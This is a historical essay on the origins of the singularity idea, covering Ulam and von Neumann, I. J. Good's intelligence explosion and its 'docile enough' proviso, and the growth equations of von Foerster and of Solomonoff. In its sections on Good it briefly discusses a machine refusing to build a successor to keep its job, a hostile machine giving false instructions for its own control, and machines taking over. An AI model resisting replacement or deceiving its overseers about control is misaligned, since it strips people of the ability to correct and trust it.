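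If a single technology prompted the conversation, nuclear energy is a better guess. Near the end of the obituary, Ulam says that von Neumann expected nuclear energy to change human society more profoundly than any technological discovery in "the previous history of the race". The phrase is similar to the one on page 5.

### How the sentence became a quotation

Many later writers have attributed Ulam's sentence to von Neumann. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Robert Smith notes that a *Forbes* article presented it as something von Neumann said in 1958, when he was already dead. Ulam's sentence is about a conversation and describes its topic. The *Forbes* version leaves out the conversation and changes "gives" to "give", which turns the topic into a complete statement that von Neumann appears to be making.

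Writers who mention Ulam make a milder form of the same mistake by treating his words as von Neumann's. Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* correctly reports that Ulam was writing about a conversation, but introduces his words with "von Neumann who said that". It adds a second definition, which it calls "alleged", in which technological progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Those words would bring von Neumann much closer to the idea of a prediction horizon, but Ulam wrote only that human affairs could not continue as they are, and did not mention whether anyone could understand what came next. Hossenfelder's Backreaction post corrects people who credit Vinge with the word, then credits von Neumann based on Ulam's sentence. The histories by Eden and by Lara and colleagues credit him on the same basis.

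An accurate credit would be "Ulam, 1958, reporting a conversation with von Neumann." This is clumsier than crediting von Neumann alone, and it makes the first known use of "singularity" in this sense less impressive, because the sentence comes from a friend's memories rather than from a theory by the designer of self-reproducing automata.

### What von Neumann published about accelerating technology

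Von Neumann wrote about the subject himself in *Can We Survive Technology?*, which *Fortune* published in 1955, when he was a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that accelerating progress was leading to a crisis, which he expected to develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980.

Von Neumann attributed the crisis to technology outgrowing the Earth, not to superior minds. Since the eighteenth century, he argued, industry had made energy cheaper, control easier and communication faster. Human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, so people had used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time rather than to finish sooner. That had eased the strain while there was room to expand. Now the effects of technology were reaching the size of the Earth, and expansion could no longer absorb further acceleration.

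Nuclear weapons were his first example, because they could decide a war before the other side could devise a defence. He wrote even more about the climate. Spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over ice would make the ice absorb more sunlight and melt, and he compared the cost to that of building the railways. He expected people to intervene in the climate within a few decades, and warned of forms of climatic warfare that nobody had yet imagined.

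In a short passage on automation, von Neumann described machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes that made only a few errors a day or week, and predicted that they would control factories and help with economic planning. He called the total progress in control "explosive", the word he used in the Illinois lectures, but here people were making the improvements. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a talk on military science, he estimated that the capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in ten years. He used this exponential growth to explain the growing sophistication of weapons. In neither piece does a machine think for itself or design its successor.

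The essay and Ulam's sentence also both describe accelerating technology and the end of an established way of life. Ulam knew the essay, since he borrows its phrase "the great globe itself" when he describes von Neumann's hopes for climate control. The essay is the best available evidence of what the two men might have been talking about, but it doesn't contain the word "singularity". It also argues that acceleration will meet a limit because the planet is finite, whereas a mathematical singularity would be a curve that goes to infinity.

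He did write that "nobody can say" when or how the crisis will end, and that most first guesses about the social effects of even smaller inventions turn out to be wrong. This is a general doubt about forecasting politics and society, not a prediction horizon, since it would apply equally to a world without computers.

Von Neumann rejected the remedy that Butler had proposed for machines. He thought a ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, and because only a world authority could enforce it. If such an authority existed, it would already have solved the international problems that made the techniques dangerous. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure" and recommended patience, flexibility and intelligence. He drew some hope from humanity's having come through similar tests before.

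## I. J. Good and the intelligence explosion, 1951 to 1970

Von Neumann had described how a machine could build something more complicated than itself, but nothing in his model made the new machine a better builder. I. J. Good argued that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine more intelligent than people would design better machines than people do. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the argument to an article Good published in 1965. But Good had already published it in 1959 and 1962, and he traced it to 1951.

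Good (1916–2009), born Isadore Jacob Gudak, studied mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*. A year into the Second World War, the British chess champion Hugh Alexander recruited him to Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat calls him Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. Good and Turing played chess and Go, and talked about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player. After the war, Max Newman recruited them both to the University of Manchester, where he planned to develop a general-purpose computer.

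Those conversations make it hard to say which of them first thought that machines might overtake people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence to both and quotes Turing's 1951 warning that people would feel "greatly humbled" by a machine cleverer than themselves, even if they could keep it subservient by turning off its power at strategic moments. But Turing's forecasts from that year do not include a machine that designs its successor, an idea that became central to Good's argument.

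### A remark in 1951 and a report in 1959

In 1951 Good reviewed a book by Douglas Hartree, a British pioneer of computing, for the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*. When he wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1962 and again in 1965, he cited page 107 of that volume of the journal as an earlier source. The citations suggest that he had the idea by 1951, but they don't show how much of the argument he had worked out, and a book review has room for little more than a remark. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* had appeared nineteen years before the review.

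Good wrote a fuller version after studying the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons, designed by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, that learned to recognize simple visual patterns. IBM had asked Good to assess it. Barrat dates the request to 1960, but Good's IBM report on perceptrons is from June 1959. Good concluded that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

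In the passage lukeprog quotes from the report, Good says that people can put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He predicts that people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle the problem. Good thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

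This passage already contains the feedback loop, the danger to humanity and a proposal for avoiding it. It doesn't explain how or when anyone would build the first machine that is "good enough". Good tried to answer both questions three years later.

### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good co-edited *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), a collection of what its editors called partly baked ideas. His chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a cliché from computing meetings, that a computer does only what people program it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought the cliché was becoming less convincing, since computers could now play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes with better proofs than their programmers would have found. One program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB are equal by comparing the triangle with its own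 mirror image, BOA.

Good suspected that programming alone might not be enough. Engineers might have to add networks with partly random connections, like those of the brain, and train the machine as parents train a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment. To judge how difficult this would be, he looked at evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms. He concluded that most of the work lay in reaching the level of a small lizard, and set out these steps:

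1. Build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. At many times the expense, build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby.
3. For "a further small percentage increase in cost", reach the level of "the baby Newton and better".
4. Educate that machine, teach it how it is constructed, and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine".

The third step is more plausible than it sounds, since Newton's brain grew from the same materials and on the same general plan as anyone else's. The first step is weaker, because the time evolution spent on a stage is a poor measure of how hard that stage would be for an engineer. Evolution was not directed toward intelligence and had no designer to learn from mistakes. Good soon revised this step. In the 1965 paper he thought a child's most remarkable achievement was becoming familiar with the world around it, before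 learning much language, and he concluded that most of the struggle would be to build a machine with the intelligence of an ape.

After the fourth step, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science". He predicted that medicine and other fields would make large advances every month, and that human scientists might have to take a secondary role. In a note he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition doesn't specify a law of growth, so Good's explosion need not be hyperbolic or even exponential. He used the word "exponentially" in the same chapter, but for the growth he expected in human work on artificial intelligence over the next eight years or so.

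Good expected the machines to eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and to design efficient robots, which would cause unemployment. The machines would therefore have to give political and economic advice to compensate for "the problems created by their own existence". He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because separate ones might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought the two machines would hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government.

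He guessed that the date would be 1978. He gave the cost as a power of ten with a margin of error in the exponent, and said it would be worth the money. The estimate was high because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches for receiving signals. But he expected electronic components to work about a million times as fast as neurons, so he thought he might have overestimated.

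Good also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines might be extremely useful for finding information and able to translate, compose music and write poetry at great speed, but produce mostly work that looked uninspired "by gifted human standards". In that case the main hope for an explosion would be biological intelligence amplification, through specially bred men and women who might then find a way past the ceiling. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling, but did not say why.

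A ceiling at that height would prevent an explosion from starting but would not stop one that had already begun. Good wrote much less in the chapter about limits above the human level. In a note, he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organize, just as companies and countries can grow too large. This might explain why people are not more intelligent, but he preferred other explanations, such as that a person with a much larger head might be top-heavy, which would not be a problem for a machine.

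A bracketed comment at the end of the chapter, signed by an editor, came closer to the main difficulty. The editor suggested that some scientific problems, such as those of psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. If designing a more intelligent machine were one of these problems, an intelligence explosion could be very slow.

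### The argument of 1965

Good presented the idea at two scientific meetings, in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished a paper based on those talks in 1964. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Good also argued for it for general readers in *New Scientist* the same year, according to *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016).

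The well-known argument is only three sentences long. With one unstated premise added, the fourth, it goes as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. The machine will use this ability, and so will the machines it designs.
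5. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
6. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good had described an explosion in science in 1962, but he now described one in intelligence itself. The second premise is the reason for the change. None of the premises establishes that anyone will build an ultraintelligent machine, so Good had to argue for that separately.

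Good was replying to the British physicist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical. But if engineers could build one, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

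Good gave no reason for his figure of twice the cost, and a remark later in the same section counts against it. Doubling the budget would buy roughly twice as many artificial neurons, but Good noted that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" If they are not, how neurons are organized matters at least as much as how many there are, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee better organization.

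The second premise is true but leaves out that designing a machine also involves building and testing prototypes. Good knew this, and warned that without better theory "the amount of experimentation might be prohibitive" for an artificial brain. A more intelligent designer would presumably need fewer experiments, but thinking faster wouldn't make a slow experiment finish sooner.

The third step is sound if a better machine is possible. If human engineers have built the best machine they can, and it far surpasses them at design, it should be able to find improvements they missed. If the improved machine is also a better designer, the same reasoning applies to it, and then to its successor.

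That reasoning leads to a series of better and better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better each one is or how long it takes to arrive. The gains could shrink at every step, as in Walsh's example, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. The claim in the fifth step that human intelligence would be left far behind doesn't depend on an explosion, because it follows from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

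The main objection to the argument is that design may get harder as machines improve. The easiest improvements usually come first, so each new machine, though better at design than its predecessors, has to improve on a machine whose obvious faults are already fixed. Progress speeds up if design ability grows faster than difficulty and slows down if it grows more slowly, though possibly only after machines are far above the human level. Good did not compare the two rates, and philosophers returned to the question with calculations decades later.

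Good guessed that a well-designed machine with about a billion components might be as capable of ultraintelligence as a carelessly designed one with ten trillion. Better design would then reduce the number of components needed by a factor of ten thousand. If the first machine were carelessly designed, its successors could improve a great deal through redesign alone. But that gain is finite, and once they had used it up, they would need new principles or more components to improve further.

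The unstated fourth premise is that the machine will cooperate. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that it could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. This would satisfy a machine that only wanted to keep its position, but one that wanted to stay as it was would object to such changes for the same reason it objected to being replaced. Its owners would then need a different machine that was willing to cooperate.

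The condition about docility applies only to the last step, since an explosion could happen whether or not the machine was docile. The condition is also a little odd, because it makes people depend on the machine for instructions on how to control it. People would have little to fear from a docile machine that gave honest instructions, and a hostile one could give false ones. Instructions would be most useful in a case Good did not discuss, in which the first machine was docile but its successors might not be. People could then ask it for advice before letting it build them.

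In 1959 Good wanted people to give machines the aim of serving human beings, which makes docility the designers' task. In 1965 he treated docility as a condition that the machine might or might not meet. Barrat complains that later writers nearly always omit this condition when they quote the passage. Good also omitted it when he repeated the claim about the last invention in his own conclusions.

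### A theory of meaning and memory

Good devoted about four pages of the paper to the value of an ultraintelligent machine and more than forty to communication, memory and meaning. He thought engineers would have to understand how the brain handles these before they could build the machine.

He began with what engineers call regeneration, in which a receiver replaces a distorted signal with a clean copy. People do the same when they remember a word but forget exactly how it sounded, or remember what a statement meant but forget its wording. Good argued that this saves an enormous amount of memory. If people could express every idea in a hundred ways, a brain that stored statements instead of meanings would need a hundred times as many entries, and 100 × 100 = 10,000 links between statements for every link between two ideas.

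He then compared remembering something to finding a document in a library from a few index terms. If D is the memory and W₁ to Wₘ are the clues, and the clues are independent of one another, then

log P(D | W₁, ..., Wₘ) = log P(D) + I(D : W₁) + ... + I(D : Wₘ)

The left side is the logarithm of the probability that D is the right memory, given all the clues. P(D) is its probability before any clue, and each I(D : W) is the logarithm of the factor by which a clue raises or lowers that probability. This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

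In ordinary language, clues are seldom independent, so the sum needs further terms for pairs of clues, triples and so on. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. Good thought that the brain handles these combinations because vast numbers of neurons work at the same time, and that only a machine with millions of parallel units might match it. He called such a machine "ultraparallel", and the need for such parallelism was his main reason for expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network.

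His account of how the brain does it was based on the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. A cell assembly is a large group of neurons that are active together for about half a second and correspond to a single conscious thought. Good added smaller groups he called subassemblies, which typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. Two thoughts are associated if they share subassemblies, and the subassemblies still active from recent thoughts help determine the next one.

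Good's example was the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite hundreds of digits of π. If Aitken had one assembly for each of the ten digits, the digit he had just said would not be enough to determine the next, because each digit is followed by different ones in different places. The last six digits usually would be enough. For example, 5 follows 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, and in Good's theory the subassemblies left over from those six digits would together activate the assembly for 5.

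He also suggested that each artificial neuron might have a tiny radio transmitter and receiver, so that two neurons could connect by tuning to similar frequencies. He thought the machine should have some kind of robot body, because that would make it easier for human teachers to train. It might also need periods of rest, like sleep, to organize what it had learned.

All this supports the premise that people could build one ultraintelligent machine, but it doesn't strengthen the case for an explosion, because Good expected the later machines to work on principles of their own. "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" he asked. In his conclusions, he wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

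In these two remarks Good comes close to claiming a prediction horizon. The first gives the right reason for one, which is that the designers would be more intelligent than the person trying to guess. lukeprog dates the idea to 1974, when the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely to be able to predict the impact of an ultraintelligent device. Lukasiewicz made the claim more directly, but he was using Good's term and echoing Good's opening sentence. Good did not treat the horizon as strict. In 1962 he had predicted what would happen after the explosion, including unemployment and the merger of the American and Russian machines.

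### Good on science fiction

Immediately after the condition about docility, on page 33 of the printed paper, Good added two sentences. He found it curious that people so rarely made "this point" except in science fiction, and he wrote, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

"This point" could refer to the problem of control or to the whole argument about the explosion. The problem of control is the more natural reading, because Good has just mentioned it. But the next paragraph is about the story in which a machine refuses to design a better one, so Good knew at least one story about machines designing machines before he published the paper. On either reading, he was telling computer scientists that fiction writers had been discussing the subject while most scholars ignored it.

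He made a similar comment a few paragraphs later, after describing how people might fear, respect or even love ultraintelligent machines. He said his remarks might appear fanciful but seemed to him "worthy of emphasis outside of science fiction". He was asking scholars to take these possibilities seriously more than he was claiming to have thought of them first.

None of this proves that Good got the idea of the intelligence explosion from a story. He didn't name the story he mentioned or say when he read it. In 1962 he had discussed a selfish machine that might not want to replace itself, and had offered the same solution, without referring to any fiction. He might have thought of the problem first and come across the story later, or read the story years earlier and forgotten to mention it. His wartime conversations with Turing and his work on neural networks are equally plausible sources.

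His remark is still strong evidence against the view that novelists borrowed the idea from scholars, because Good is the scholar usually credited with it. Later writers have made the remark easy to overlook. The Decoder's text of Vinge's 1993 paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, ends its quotation from Good at the condition about docility, just before the two sentences on science fiction. Barrat restores the condition and also stops there. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on the science fiction film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

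### The forecasts

Good soon extended his guess of 1978 by 22 years, writing in his 1965 paper that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody had built one by either date.

These were real forecasts, unlike Campbell's invasion of 2538, and a critic can fairly count them as failures. The later forecast is a milder failure, since "more probable than not" could mean a probability only slightly above one half. But Good had little evidence for either date. His estimates of neurons and component speeds bear on how large a machine would have to be and what it might cost, but he had no comparable way to estimate how long people would take to learn to design one. He expected close cooperation between people and computers to produce results by about 1980 that would attract large grants for the rest of the work.

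The argument about an explosion concerns only what would happen after someone built the first ultraintelligent machine, so the failed dates don't refute it. They do count against Good's view that building that machine would be relatively easy once engineers had built one as intelligent as an ape, though nobody had tested that view by the end of the century either.

Good predicted the technology more accurately than the dates. Barrat thinks Good was "more right than he knew" about neural networks, and lists their use in handwriting recognition, financial modelling and robot control. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are also large neural networks that handle ordinary language well. Their developers train them partly by reinforcement, as Good expected, but the systems do not use the radio connections between artificial neurons that he envisaged.

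### From survival to extinction

Good was never sure that an ultraintelligent machine would benefit people. In the 1965 paper he tried to estimate its value in "keyneses", a unit based on John Maynard Keynes's value to the world, which the economist C. F. Carter had put at £100,000 million or more. Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it could make humanity redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, or about £100 million, to build it.

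By 1970 Good was paying more attention to the risk. In a paper on the future social repercussions of computers, which lukeprog quotes, he called for an association to study ultraintelligent machines, even if the chance of having one soon was small. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980. He doubted that being ready to switch such a machine off would be enough to control it, and thought people should pay attention to its motivation.

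He also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people completely. A society of machines might continue "in a complex and interesting manner", but if the machines were not conscious, nobody would be there to find it interesting. He gave such a world a value of zero. He thought this was still better than the negative value of many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury.

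Good's call for an association differs from his earlier writing, which tended to leave the problems caused by machines for machines to solve. In 1959 he wrote that the fate of humanity depended on how the machines handled the problem, in 1962 that they would give advice on the troubles they had caused, and in 1965 that the machine would explain how to control it. He returned to this approach in 1982, suggesting that people might first build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems in designing an ethical one. This raises the same difficulty as docility, because people would have to trust the machine's answer before they knew whether its ethics were any good.

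In 1998 the Computer Society of the IEEE, an engineers' organization, gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy years later from Leslie Pendleton, who had been Good's assistant and friend for decades at Virginia Tech, where Good had worked since 1967. In the biography, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

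Good's views changed less than Barrat suggests by calling this a U-turn. Barrat says he had previously grouped Good with optimists such as Kurzweil, but Good had mentioned the extermination of the human race as early as 1959, and in 1965 he didn't know whether the machine's value would be positive or negative. He did change his mind about competition between countries. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines meeting at a summit and joining together, perhaps leading to world government. By 1998 he thought the same kind of rivalry would prevent anyone from stopping in time.

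## Two equations that reach infinity on a date: von Foerster in 1960 and Solomonoff in 1985

Good gave no equation for the growth of his intelligence explosion, so nobody could calculate from his argument how fast it would go. Two other papers do give a growth equation, and in both it reaches infinity in a finite time. In 1960 the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the American AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985) asked what would happen once machines joined the research that makes computers cheaper. With one plausible set of figures, his equation reached infinity in about 11 years.

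### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They began with the usual biological model, in which each extra animal adds to the competition for food, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population levels off. Fruit flies in a milk bottle behave roughly like this.

Von Foerster and his coauthors thought people might differ from other animals because they communicate. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete, but people can form coalitions, and a large enough coalition makes humanity a single player in a game against nature. If a larger coalition protects its members better and improves their lives, the population's growth rate should rise with its size.

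Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate, meaning births minus deaths per person per year. Then dN/dt = aN. If a is constant, growth is exponential. The authors assumed instead that

a = a₀N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are positive constants. Population then grows at the rate dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

To see why this leads to infinity, consider the quantity N^(−1/k), which shrinks as the population grows. Its rate of change is

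−(1/k) × N^(−1/k − 1) × dN/dt = −a₀/k

which is constant. A quantity that falls at a constant rate reaches zero on a definite date, and N^(−1/k) can reach zero only if N becomes infinite. If t₀ is that date, then

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K = (k/a₀)^k

For any positive k, N reaches infinity at a finite time. If the growth rate depends more weakly on population, this happens later.

To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that they suspected of merely repeating others. The best fit gave these values:

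- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
- K = 179 billion, plus or minus 14 billion
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. For 1960, the time left is 66.87 years, and 66.87^0.99 is about 64.1. The formula therefore gives 179 billion / 64.1, or about 2.8 billion people. The actual population was about 3 billion.

Von Foerster and his coauthors had called the growth rate a "weak function" of population, but with their fitted k the dependence is strong. Because k is close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, so doubling the population roughly doubles its growth rate. In the growth model that Sandberg discusses, this corresponds to an exponent φ of about 2. Each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀. From 1960, the first would take about 34 years and the second about 17.

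In 1960, two years after Ulam's tribute to von Neumann, von Foerster and his coauthors called t₀ an "interesting singularity". They meant the pole in their formula, not a break in history caused by technology. They expected technology to keep everyone fed, so that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". They did not discuss intelligent machines.

Von Foerster and his co-authors thought they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they did not claim a prediction horizon either. They calculated that, with the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

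The exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, was probably a joke. The estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, *Time* magazine wrote soon after publication that he did not really believe humanity would multiply to infinity and wanted a sensational illustration of where rapid growth leads. He and his colleagues did seriously propose a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, which would mean roughly halving the birth rate.

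### What happened to the population forecast

Demographers attacked the paper at once. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) describes one objection, that the population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. This is correct, but it limits the formula only near the end, because the doubling time doesn't fall to nine months until mid-2025, when the formula already gives about 120 billion people. Another critic, Harold Dorn, wrote in *Science* two years after the paper that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time.

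Dorn was wrong about the speed. The figures below, in billions, come from *Doomsday Friday* (2026), by the policy scholar Roger Pielke, and Blu Radio's *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta* (2026).

| Year | Formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.65 | 3.97 |
| 2000 | 6.87 | 6.25 |
| 2026 | More than 200 | 8.3 |

The historian Alan MacEachern says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms says in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. The accounts differ little, since the formula's prediction and the actual population were very close in those years.

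The problem was visible in growth rates much earlier than in totals. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* puts the peak of world population growth at about 2.3 per cent a year in 1963. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.55 per cent for 1963, so the real population was growing faster than the formula predicted. After that, the real growth rate fell while the formula's kept rising, but the formula's total took three decades to catch up with the real one.

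The population growth rate peaked in 1963, three years after von Foerster's forecast. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Someone who compared only totals in 1975 could still have concluded that the forecast was too cautious, and Blu Radio reports that some researchers did suggest that growth was running ahead of it.

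The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the paper in an essay for *Science* in October 2026. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he found the mathematics sound and noted that hyperbolic projections had been more accurate than conventional ones, which kept underestimating population in the 1960s and 1970s. He argued that the mistake was to treat a temporary pattern as a lasting law. Someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach its present population by the year 1000.

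Birchenall's example also weakens the paper's claim that its curve described two millennia. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told Tiroler Tageszeitung that the model fits exceptionally well from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century. That period is much shorter than the one the authors fitted their curve to.

People did roughly what von Foerster had recommended, but without a peoplo-stat to make them. MacEachern says the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Pielke explains that families chose to have fewer children as incomes rose, schooling expanded and people moved to cities. Researchers marked 13 November 2026 with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026).

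### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff had been at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name, as Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recounts. He invented algorithmic probability, a general method of prediction, in 1960. His 1985 paper appeared in the journal *Human Systems Management* and divides progress in AI into seven milestones, the first of which had already happened:

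- **A:** the Dartmouth meeting.
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, including the kinds that people call creative.
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a useful form.
- **E:** a machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields for which its makers designed it, such as mathematics and science.
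- **F:** a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity.

He considered B the main bottleneck. He thought it could take from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Too few people were working on general theory, partly because expert systems, programs that apply many facts about one field, had become profitable and were drawing graduate students into industry. After B, he thought C and D might take as little as five or ten years, E a few years more, and F not much more than another ten. With the likelier range for B, F would arrive between about 2005 and the early 2030s.

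Milestone C is the closest to Good's idea, and Solomonoff reported that researchers had already tried to reach it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for its own use, though Lenat was optimistic. These failures involved real programs, so they are better evidence about self-improvement than anything Good had, but they show only that it was hard in 1985.

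### The infinity point

Solomonoff's calculation needs only a growing number of machines about as capable as human researchers, not a machine that redesigns its own mind. These machines help make computing cheaper, so the same money can buy more of them.

He defined c as the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and set it to 1 at the start. He defined x as the amount of computing power a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R as the rate of spending on artificial researchers. His two equations are

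dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff's first equation means the research community grows faster if people spend more or if each dollar buys more computing. The second means the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff thought the cost of computing was halving every four years, so A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. When machines double the size of the community, the halving time drops to two years.

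Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic with an exponent of 2, almost the same as in the population equation. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

To set the starting date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He estimated that several thousand scientists and engineers at most were responsible for advances in computer science, and used 10,000 machines to match them, which would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold in forty years, to $100 million, so the run would begin in 2025. At that price, $10 million would buy a tenth of a community, so spending that much each year gives R = 0.1.

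Solving the equation with that value gives the following run.

| Size of community | Time since the start | Time for computing costs to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 years | About 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 years | About 15 days |
| 1,000 | About 4 days before the infinity point | About 1.5 days |

The infinity point comes after 11.0 years, in 2036. Solomonoff gave 11.11 years, and his other results are also about a tenth of a year too long. Total spending up to that point would be about $110 million.

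Solomonoff calculated that the infinity point would arrive after 4.62 years at ten times the spending, and after 21.51 years at a tenth of it. This hundredfold difference in spending moves the date by only about 17 years because most of the growth comes from the falling cost of computing.

The last rows of the table are hard to believe. Researchers would have to invent a new generation of computers, build factories for it and replace the old machines in about two weeks, then do it again faster. The equation leaves out manufacturing and testing, which take time no matter how many researchers there are. Even a fixed delay of a few months between an invention and its use would change the curve well before the community had grown a hundredfold.

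The equation also assumes that research on computing never gets harder. Suppose instead that each time computing becomes twice as cheap, the next percentage gain takes twice as much research. The second equation then becomes d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x, and the infinity point disappears. The community still grows, but exponentially, doubling about every five years at the same spending. It reaches 100 times its original size after about 36 years instead of 11. Machines help to build more machines in both versions, so whether the loop leads to infinity depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Good had also left that question open.

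Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. Past reductions had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technologies to reduce costs by several more orders of magnitude, but for any further reduction he had only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years, and that this would be enough for milestone G.

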